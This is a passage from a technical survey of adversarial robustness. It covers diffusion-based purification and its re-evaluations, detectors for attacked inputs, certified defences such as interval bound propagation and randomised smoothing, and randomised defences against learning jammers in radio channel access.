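The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. In the main CIFAR-10 setting it is about 0.9, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a pixel by about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is roughly five times larger and hides the perturbation. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise is added. However, too much noise also hides the object in the image, so robust accuracy first rises and then falls as noise increases.

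On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 70.64 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.02 per cent on clean images. At the time, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24 per cent robust accuracy. DiffPure's greater advantage was that it was not trained for any particular attack. In a separate test, a network trained against l-infinity attacks scored 49.0 per cent under those attacks, 19.2 per cent under l2 attacks and 4.8 per cent under an attack that warps the image. DiffPure scored 70.0, 70.9 and 55.0 per cent under the same three attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification is too slow for real-time use and cannot handle colour distortions.

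### Lower figures for purification

These results depended on how well the attacker could compute gradients through the purifier. Computing them exactly requires working back through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

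Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead gave the attacker an approximate purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes it small enough to calculate gradients directly. PGD with these gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84 per cent, compared with 74.38 per cent for PGD with adjoint gradients. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60 per cent, because it is not well suited to randomised defences. Another re-evaluation, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), found 45.83 per cent.

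Another problem is that DiffPure adds fresh random noise each time it purifies an image, so the classifier may label the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that testing only one purification of each image understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. If an image has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the system on each attempt, it has a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts.

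Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code of all the earlier evaluations they examined. In some, for example, rounding probably made the attack compute gradients at slightly different time steps from those the purifier used. They corrected the code and measured accuracy in several ways. "Worst of ten" counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong answer. In "majority vote", a defence they proposed, the system purifies the image several times and gives the most common answer.

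| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, one purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 | 3.13% |

The last three rows are for a larger classifier than the first. For a single purification, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05 per cent, about the same as Lee and Kim's figure, so much of the further drop comes from counting repeated attempts. Which figure matters depends on the system, because a spammer can resubmit an image as often as they like, while a camera frame usually reaches a car's classifier only once.

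The low-frequency attack has no norm budget, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others. It changes neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth changes that the added noise does not drown out, and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep the result close to the original. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help. With a smaller network, the combination's accuracy was 0.78 per cent.

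Even the majority vote does worse than the PGD-trained network from 2017, which RobustBench lists at 44.04 per cent, and it requires ten purifications per image. DiffPure may be better against unfamiliar attacks, but the figures supporting this came from the evaluation that Lee and Kim showed to be too weak.

Later work also questions whether purifiers clean images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that they mainly use randomness to hide the best direction of attack. In the original experiments, a version of DiffPure that removed noise along a fixed path scored only 39.86 per cent, which supports this view. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification seldom restores the original input and more often smooths the perturbation. Kassis and colleagues add that the diffusion model is itself a neural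 network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the denoising towards the wrong class.

### Predicting what an agent should see

A squeezer or purifier uses only the altered image, but an agent can also use earlier frames. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a separate network to predict the current frame from past frames and the agent's past actions. The agent's policy then processes both the predicted frame and the observed one. If the resulting action probabilities differ enough, the detector reports an attack, and the agent can act on the predicted frame instead.

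In Pong, for example, an attacker might add a false ball below the real one. The policy gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on the predicted frame, which contains only the real ball, and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 on the observed frame. The l1 distance is 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.5, so the detector raises an alarm and the paddle moves up. Because the detector compares actions instead of pixels, a slightly blurred prediction does no harm if the policy would act the same way on it.

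In tests on five Atari games, the method compared favourably with other detectors at spotting attacks and preserving the agent's reward. It also has an advantage over feature squeezing, because an attacker who alters the current frame also alters every squeezed copy of it, but cannot alter a prediction made from earlier, clean frames. This advantage shrinks during a sustained attack, when the predictor must work from altered frames or from its own earlier predictions, whose errors accumulate.

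The method also works only against false observations. In the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the opponent really is lying contorted on the ground, so a good predictor would forecast its posture and the method would detect no attack. A genuine change in the environment can also look like an attack, and the same problem arises with jamming.

### Flagging inputs near a boundary

The detectors above rely on patterns that a new attack might avoid. In October 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derived a check from a property that every successful attack within an l2 budget must have. A classifier's margin on an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores, and it is zero on the boundary between two classes. An attacker with a small budget can push an image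 across the boundary but not far beyond it, so the altered image has a small margin:

margin of a successful adversarial example ≤ c × L × ε

Here ε is the budget and c is a fixed constant. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its outputs can change for a given change in the input. If c × L is 2 and ε is 0.5, every successful adversarial example has a margin of at most 1. A detector that rejects all inputs with margins up to 1 catches every such example, whatever method produced it. It also rejects a clean image with a margin of 0.7, though it accepts one with a margin of 3.

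The guarantee requires a value of L that is valid for all inputs. Some networks are designed to have one, but the constraint lowers accuracy on clean inputs. For an ordinary network, the upper limits on L that can be calculated are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each input by adding a small perturbation and observing how the outputs change. The guarantee then holds only for inputs where the estimate is high enough.

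On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors refused every tested adversarial example within the budget, and the guarantee covered 62 to 82 per cent of them. But with an l2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10, one of the detectors also refused 93.6 per cent of clean images. This would make it useless in most systems, even those that can pass refused images to a person.

The method did much better on ImageNet with a budget of 0.1. It caught every attack with 3.6 per cent false alarms, while the strongest rival without a guarantee caught 89.5 per cent with 11.2 per cent false alarms. But that budget is very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change only about 650 of the 150,000 numbers in a typical ImageNet input by a single 8-bit step each.

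The false alarms at the larger budget occur because many clean images lie close to an ordinary classifier's decision boundaries. Adversarial training increases that distance. When Zhang and colleagues put the same detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it rejected 32.2 per cent of clean images instead of 93.6 per cent and still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks. Adding the check requires no retraining, but at this budget it is practical only for a model that has already been made more robust.

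## Defences that come with a proof

Robust accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may succeed where these fail. The figure falls whenever somebody finds a better attack, as happened to DiffPure. A certificate gives a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. If the proof is sound, no new attack within the budget can reduce certified accuracy.

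The two limits can differ even for small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small convolutional network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the eight as a two.

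Exhaustive search gives a definite answer, but its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Most certificates come from faster methods, which sometimes fail to certify a safe input but never certify a vulnerable one.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range. Suppose a network has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and two neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs, and the second subtracts the second input from the first. Each outputs its result, or zero if the result is negative. The correct class wins if the first output exceeds the second, and here its margin is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

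1. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The first neuron's output lies between 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.
3. The second neuron's output lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The margin stays positive, so the answer is certified. The true minimum is 0.6, which is higher than the method's bound because the method combines two values that can't occur together. The first neuron reaches 0.8 only when the first input is 0.5, while the second reaches 0.4 only when that input is 0.7. With a budget of 0.25, the method calculates a lowest margin of −0.2 and issues no certificate, although no permitted attack can push the margin below 0.3.

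For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal and colleagues track the midpoint of each range and its radius, which is half its width:

new midpoint = W × midpoint + b

new radius = |W| × radius

Here |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, and for an ordinary deep network they usually end up too wide to prove anything.

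Certified training teaches the network to keep the ranges narrow. Gowal and colleagues calculate worst-case scores for each training image, giving the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. They then minimise

training loss = κ × loss(normal scores) + (1 − κ) × loss(worst-case scores)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½, while ε rises gradually from zero. This method overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training underestimates it if its attack misses the worst input. On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the method raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78 to 32.04 per cent.

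Researchers have since found that training on tighter bounds usually gives worse results, apparently because the loss becomes harder to minimise. The best recent methods instead combine interval bounds with ordinary attacks. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network with PGD. They then train a "student" of the same design to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on the clean versions, and add an interval loss with a small weight. Reducing that weight improved both clean and certified accuracy up to a point, but reducing it further made certified accuracy collapse.

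The table gives their results for l-infinity budgets. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Teacher: clean / AutoAttack | Student: clean / AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

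Melis and colleagues estimate the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero because their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. This reflects a limit of the verifier and doesn't show that attacks on those images exist. For the student at 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy is less than one percentage point above certified accuracy, so AutoAttack missed very few vulnerable images.

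SortNet, which has an unusual design that limits how much its outputs can change, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent at 8/255. This is still 33 points below the RobustBench leader, which scores 73.71 per cent at the same budget. The need for a proof explains only part of that gap. Under AutoAttack, the student scores about 5 points below its own teacher, but the teacher is itself more than 30 points below the RobustBench leader, a much larger network trained on far more images. The student loses more in clean accuracy, where it scores 20 points below the teacher.

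### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, methods that traced bounds through a network could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem by treating the network as a black box. Its classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and runs the network on all of them. It returns the class that the network predicts most often.

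If the network gives the most common class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, no change with an l2 size below this radius can alter the answer:

radius = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that radius by changing one brightness value by 0.64 or a hundred values by 0.064 each.

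The proof considers the network that would be easiest to attack, given only these probabilities. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and 90 per cent of the cloud lies in the region that the network assigns to the winning class. An attack moves the whole cloud. The winning class loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's path. That boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64, for 90 per cent of the cloud to lie on the near side. Moving the cloud by 0.64 puts its centre on the boundary and cuts the winning class to half the votes. Any other region with the same 90 per cent keeps at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for every network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

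Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. Each certificate had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the defender can conclude only that pA is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Classifying an image without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, though the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images.

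More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifiers had certified accuracies of 49 per cent at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Their clean accuracies were 67, 57 and 44 per cent respectively.

Smoothing is much weaker against l-infinity attacks. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the l-infinity radius for Gaussian noise as the l2 radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an l2 radius of 0.64 becomes about 3/255. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so the same l2 radius becomes less than half of one 8-bit brightness step. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take an l2 radius of about 6.

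Hong and colleagues try to improve smoothing by giving each pixel its own amount of noise. The size of the change allowed to the attacker then also varies by pixel, and the defender can put the most noise where it harms recognition least. They report large gains in certified accuracy. However, a guarantee against attacks in any direction depends on the pixel with the least noise. If one pixel has half the standard noise and another has double, the radius guaranteed across all directions is half what the same probabilities would give with standard noise.

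Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, add noise inside the network and limit how much each layer can magnify a change. They report higher l2 certified accuracy than six earlier methods, but their comparison leaves out a 2023 method by Carlini and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. That method reached about 71 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. The table gives the results of Dhar and colleagues, using the better of their two noise levels at each radius:

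| l2 radius | CIFAR-10 certified accuracy | ImageNet certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| 2.0 | 12.5% | 24.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, the RobustBench models averaged 76.36 per cent accuracy under attack, about 20 points above the certified figure in the table.

There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. First, the paper lists plain smoothing's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 36.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and zero at 1.0, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 49 and 37 per cent, so the improvement over earlier work is smaller than it appears. Second, and more seriously, Dhar and colleagues show that each block of their network can at most double a change in its input, and conclude that the same limit holds for a stack of blocks. In general, two such blocks in a row can quadruple a change, and ten can multiply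 it by about a thousand. Unless something else in the design prevents this, the proof is mistaken and the true radii are smaller than the listed ones.

### Certificates for actions

An agent's certificate can cover its estimate of an action's value, its choice of action, or the total reward it earns. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) describe an early method of the first kind, CARRL (2020), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. CARRL uses interval bounds to find the lowest Q-value each action could have, given that the true state is within ε of the observed one, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If one action's value lies between 2 and 9 and another's between 4 and 6, CARRL picks the second, although the first has the higher midpoint. The weakness, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) note in *Policy Smoothing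 for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, is that Q-values are the network's own estimates, so a guarantee about them does not guarantee the reward.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies the agent's action. It averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, and applies Cohen and colleagues' formula with the two highest values in place of pA and pB. The resulting radii can be small because good actions often have similar values. If Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the best two are 6 and 5, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.06, a tenth of the radius in the image example.

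In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell as the ball moved back and forth. Agents trained with RADIAL had the largest radii in Freeway, and those trained with the SA penalty had the largest in Pong. Until then, researchers had tested both defences mainly with attacks, so these results support them independently.

### Certificates for reward

If every action in an episode has a certificate and the environment has no randomness, the total reward is guaranteed too. But a single uncertified action breaks this guarantee, because it may lead to states that the agent never visited in the original episode. CROP therefore searches through the possible episodes. At each state it lists the actions that an attack within the budget could cause, follows each one, and reports the lowest total reward on any branch. The number of branches can grow exponentially. If an attacker can choose between two actions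 at 20 steps, there are about a million possible episodes. In Pong, the search gave non-zero guarantees only for a narrow range of small budgets.

The alternative is to smooth the whole episode. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation, plays many episodes and records the total rewards. Wu and colleagues then bound the reward under attack by reading off a lower percentile of these results:

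guaranteed p-th percentile under attack = p′-th percentile without attack, where p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, ε is the budget per step and H is the number of steps. The square root appears because an attacker who uses an l2 budget of ε at every step uses a total l2 budget of ε√H over the episode.

Suppose ε is a tenth of σ. Over 100 steps, ε√H/σ is 1, so the guaranteed median reward is the 16th percentile of the agent's results without an attack. Over 1,000 steps, with the same limit on the attacker at each step, it falls to the 0.08th percentile, roughly the agent's worst episode in 1,300, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

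An attacker can also react to what has already happened, a case that the proof used for images does not cover. An attack on an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a fixed amount without changing its shape. In an episode, the attacker can see how the noise at the first step affected the agent, and attack the second step only if the agent is in a weak position. This shifts only part of the cloud. The result is no longer a shifted normal distribution, so Cohen and colleagues' argument about a flat boundary does not apply.

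Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof in two steps. They first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, since some fixed rule for reacting to past events always does at least as much damage. They then showed that the worst result any such rule can achieve, over all possible environments and agents, is no worse than that of an attacker who spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation. That attack is a fixed shift again, so the familiar formula returns:

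probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here p is the probability of success without an attack and B is the l2 budget for the whole episode. An agent that wins 95 per cent of noisy games still wins at least 74 per cent if B equals σ, but only 36 per cent if B is twice σ. Setting B to ε√H gives the same subtraction as in CROP's percentile formula, so the attacker's ability to react makes the proof harder but does not weaken the guarantee.

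Kumar and colleagues tested this on short tasks, including a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps. In this version of Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed agents was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack. In a full game of Pong, however, the guarantees were too weak to be useful, and they cannot be strengthened without further assumptions about the game.

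Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, note that the guaranteed reward of smoothed agents drops quickly to zero as the radius grows, and that the usual training on noisy observations does not directly prevent this. Their method trains a reference network to learn Q-values in the ordinary way, and trains the agent's own network to imitate the reference network's actions, with an extra loss term that enlarges the certified radius at each step. In the best cases, this doubled the guaranteed reward.

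Li and colleagues trained agents to be averse to risk. Their objective subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of the reward, so an even chance of 0 or 10 might count as about 3.8 instead of 5. Moderate aversion raised the guaranteed reward, especially for larger budgets, but stronger aversion lowered it again because the agents became too cautious. Smoothing penalties had the same side effect on HalfCheetah.

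### What a certificate secures

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure, mainly because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label gets a certificate for all of them. An adversarial image can also have a certificate if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong class, so an operator can't conclude from a certificate that nobody has tampered with the image.

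Defenders of certificates have a good answer to the first example. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. They also have a partial answer to the second. Suppose the classifier certifies an image at a radius of 0.6, and an attacker had moved that image by less than 0.6. The original image lies within the certified radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. If that label is wrong, the attack didn't cause the error. To create a misleading certificate, the attacker must move the image by more than the certificate's radius.

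The disagreement is therefore about whether the operator knows the attacker's limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known budget in the right norm, but they doubt that real attackers will stay within such a budget. An l2 certificate offers little protection against someone who makes tiny changes to every pixel, and usually none against someone who rotates the image. Defenders can convert a certificate from one norm to another or combine several, but conversion shrinks the radius and each extra certificate takes more computation.

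Certificates may help an attacker, because a published radius shows which nearby images are not worth searching. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would keep the radii from an outsider who can only submit images, but a white-box attacker could calculate them.

Their last concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other safeguards, a result they call "security theater". They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by saying that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. They support this claim about behaviour with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with cases in which a certificate misled anyone. Such cases would be hard to find, since by their own account certified defences have hardly been used outside the laboratory.

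## Channel choices that a jammer cannot learn

The attackers that beat KataGo and the simulated runners trained against victims that did not change. A learning jammer likewise needs a pattern in the transmitter's channel choices that lasts long enough to learn and exploit. The transmitter can defend itself by choosing channels partly at random, or by changing its pattern before the jammer learns it.

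Frequency hopping relies on unpredictability, but its sequences are usually only pseudo-random. Many radios generate them with a linear feedback shift register, a simple circuit whose structure and current state determine all its future output. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) warns that an attacker who reconstructs the structure and state can predict the hops, and suggests using quantum sources of randomness instead. A transmitter that must also find good channels needs more than better randomness.

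Wang and colleagues cite two earlier works that developed these ideas outside radio. One is about hiding which of several policies is in use, and the other is about limiting how often a player may choose any one action.

### Policies that an observer cannot copy

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, asked how the owner of a policy can stop an observer from copying it. The usual way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the observer records many pairs of states and actions and trains a new policy to choose the recorded actions. The defence is to train several policies, called experts, that all do the task fairly well. The owner picks one at random for each episode and keeps it until the end. The observer's records don't show which expert was acting, so the clone learns a mixture:

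clone's probability of action a in state s = Σᵢ P(expert i | s) × πᵢ(a | s)

Suppose two experts pass through the same square of a grid equally often, and one always leaves it to the left while the other always leaves it upwards. The clone will go left half the time and up half the time. This does no harm if both routes are good, so the experts have to learn behaviour that works on its own and fails when mixed. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained them to maximise

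(expected return of the ensemble) − β × (expected return of the clone)

where β sets how much the owner will sacrifice to spoil the copy. No clone exists during training, but the second term is easy to estimate. The program plays extra episodes in which it draws a new expert at every step instead of once per episode.

They tested two experts on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent loses a point for every step it takes to reach one corner. The best possible policy averages −9 points. For comparison, they also cloned ordinary pairs of policies, some about as good as the adversarial ensemble and some much worse. Each clone learned from a million recorded steps.

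| Policies | Their own return | Return of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ensemble | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, similar quality | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Ordinary, poor quality | −44.59 | −44.52 |

With this protection, the owner's ensemble needed about 7 more steps per episode than the best policy, and the clone needed 28 more than the ensemble. The experts achieved this by taking detours and standing still in certain squares next to the goal.

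The defence assumes that the observer looks only at the current state. An observer who remembers the episode so far can often work out which expert is acting and copy it. When Zhan and colleagues trained ensembles against an observer with memory, the gap in performance between ensemble and clone almost disappeared, because either both did well or both did badly. This matters for radio because Wang and colleagues' jammer takes its recent observations as input, and so has a memory. If a jammer already knows all of a transmitter's policies, hiding which one is in use will not protect the transmitter for long.

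### A limit on any single choice

The second idea works even against an observer with a perfect memory. Balcan, Blum and Chen (2018), in *Diversified Strategies for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Multiagent Systems*, consider a courier who carries valuable documents and can take several routes. If the courier never gives any route more than a 10 per cent chance, a thief who waits on one route succeeds at most one time in ten, however long the thief has studied the courier. In general, with n actions and a diversification level d between 1/n and 1, the rule is

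probability of any action ≤ 1/(d × n)

At d = 1/n the rule has no effect, and at d = 1 it forces an even spread across the channels. For 16 channels, d = 0.25 limits each channel to 25 per cent.

A player can learn while obeying the rule. After each round, the method of Balcan and colleagues multiplies the probability of every action by (1 − γ) raised to the power of that action's loss, so actions with large losses become less likely. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and, if any exceeds the limit, moves to the closest permitted set. Whatever the opponent does,

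total loss ≤ (1 + γ) × (total loss of the best fixed permitted strategy) + ln(1/d)/γ

If that strategy would lose 5,000 points over 10,000 rounds, then with d = 0.25 and γ = 0.02 the learner loses at most 5,100 + 69 = 5,169 points.

The limit can greatly increase the player's losses. If one action never loses anything and all the others always lose a point, a 25 per cent limit raises the average loss from 0 to 0.75. Balcan and colleagues proved that the increase is small when the game's losses are random and there are many actions. They also simulated a player with ten actions and a rare disaster that wipes out everything earned from the best action. With d = 0.4, again a limit of 25 per cent, the player did well with or without the disaster. An unrestricted player earned more in normal conditions but very little when the disaster struck.

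Their guarantee doesn't help a transmitter directly, because it compares the learner with the best *fixed* strategy. When the good channels rotate, each channel is good one eighth of the time, so any fixed set of probabilities over channel numbers succeeds in 12.5 per cent of slots. Wang and colleagues attach the probabilities to ranks instead. The transmitter's network ranks the channels from most to least promising, and the transmitter then chooses at random among the ranks.

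### The 16-channel experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their defences in their 16-channel simulation, where two channels are good at a time and the good pair usually changes from slot to slot. The transmitter's input is a table of the last 16 slots, with +1 for a channel it tried and found good, −1 for one it found bad, and 0 for each channel it did not try. Without jamming, the transmitter chooses a good channel about 95 per cent of the time if it always follows its network. If it explores by picking a random channel a tenth of the time, its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 12.5, or about 87 per cent. Exploration lowers accuracy but helps the transmitter adapt when conditions change.

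The jammer's reward also takes four values rather than two. The jammer receives +1 for choosing the same channel as the transmitter if that channel is good, and +0.5 if it is bad. If it chooses a different channel, it receives −1 when the transmitter's channel is good and −0.5 when it is bad. This assumes that the jammer can tell whether it chose the transmitter's channel, for example by listening for acknowledgements.

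The transmitter keeps learning, so a jammer that simply kept attacking would push it towards a new policy. The jammer avoids this with a repeating cycle:

1. It listens for 200 slots without jamming and retrains from a saved copy of its first policy.
2. It jams. While the transmitter's accuracy is below 30 per cent, the jammer stops updating its network, because a failing transmitter is a bad example to learn from.
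3. When accuracy climbs back above 30 per cent, or after 2,000 slots, it stops jamming and lets the transmitter return to its old habits.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues explain the pause using a simpler jammer in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Multichannel Access*. When the jammer retrained without pausing, the transmitter's accuracy gradually recovered, partly because the jammer was learning from a disrupted transmitter. A pause gives the jammer a stable and successful pattern to copy. The cycle therefore works only if the transmitter returns to its earlier behaviour, and all three defences hinder that return.

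For each test, Wang and colleagues trained the transmitter for 500,000 slots and the jammer for 200,000. The jammer attacked from slot 2,000 with no limit on its power use, and the defence began at slot 2,400.

| Situation | Channel-access accuracy |
|---|---|
| No jammer, no exploration | about 95% |
| No jammer, 10% exploration | above 85% |
| Jammer, no defence, 10% exploration | 14% |
| Jammer, PID-controlled randomisation | 39% |
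| Jammer, randomisation guided by an imitation jammer | about 90% |
| Jammer, switching between orthogonal policies | about 52% |

The same three defences appear in the journal article by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), *Resilient Dynamic Channel Access via Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Randomising with feedback

An actor network gives a probability for each channel, but the highest is often close to 1, so a transmitter that draws from these probabilities is easy to predict. Wang and colleagues replace them with a fixed list: p(1) for the top-ranked channel, a smaller p(2) for the second, and so on. If the list keeps the transmitter close to the network's first choice, the jammer can follow it, but if the list lets it stray further, the transmitter ends up on bad channels even without jamming.

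Their answer is to adjust the list as accuracy changes, using an idea from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Engineers use PID controllers to hold a machine at a target, correcting it according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The transmitter uses its recent accuracy in place of the error:

score(i) = p(i) + K₁(i) × A + K₂(i) × B + K₃(i) × (B − C)

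A is the sum of the accuracy values over the last 10 slots, B over the last 200, and C over the 200 before those. The transmitter sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total to get the probability of choosing the channel with rank i. The weights K grow with i, so high accuracy shifts probability towards low-ranked channels.

Suppose three channels have p = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first correction applies, with K₁ = 0, 0.02 and 0.04. If nine of the last ten slots succeeded, the scores are 0.6, 0.48 and 0.46, which gives probabilities of 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30. If only one succeeded, the probabilities are 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13.

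A sudden rise in accuracy often means that the jammer has paused its attack to listen. The transmitter then picks worse channels, because erratic choices spoil the jammer's training data. When accuracy is low, the jammer is probably attacking and has stopped learning, so the transmitter can go back to the channels it predicts are best.

When only two channels are good, a transmitter that chooses among the three top-ranked channels with probabilities of 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30 would pick a bad one in 30 per cent of slots, even with no jammer and a perfect ranking. This helps explain why the defence reaches only 39 per cent in the experiment.

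Wang and colleagues say that this defence makes no assumption about the attacker and suits any kind of jamming. It does assume that, after a jammed transmission, the transmitter can tell whether the channel would otherwise have been good. If so, the transmitter gives itself a reward of 0.5 instead of −1, so that it does not learn to avoid good channels. If the transmitter cannot tell, accuracy settles at about 30 per cent.

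### Randomising only when a hit is likely

Choosing a channel at random doesn't help in slots where the jammer would have missed anyway. The second defence tries to identify those slots by training an imitation of the jammer inside the transmitter, much as a black-box attacker trains a substitute model. The transmitter can do this because it knows its own history of channel choices, which is what the real jammer is trying to learn from. The imitation receives a reward of +1 when it picks the same channel as the transmitter and −1 otherwise.

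In each slot the transmitter ranks the channels, asks the imitation for its prediction, and follows this rule:

- If the imitation predicts any channel other than the top-ranked one, use the top-ranked channel.
- If the imitation predicts the top-ranked channel, choose the channel with rank i with probability p(i), where p(1) is below 0.5.

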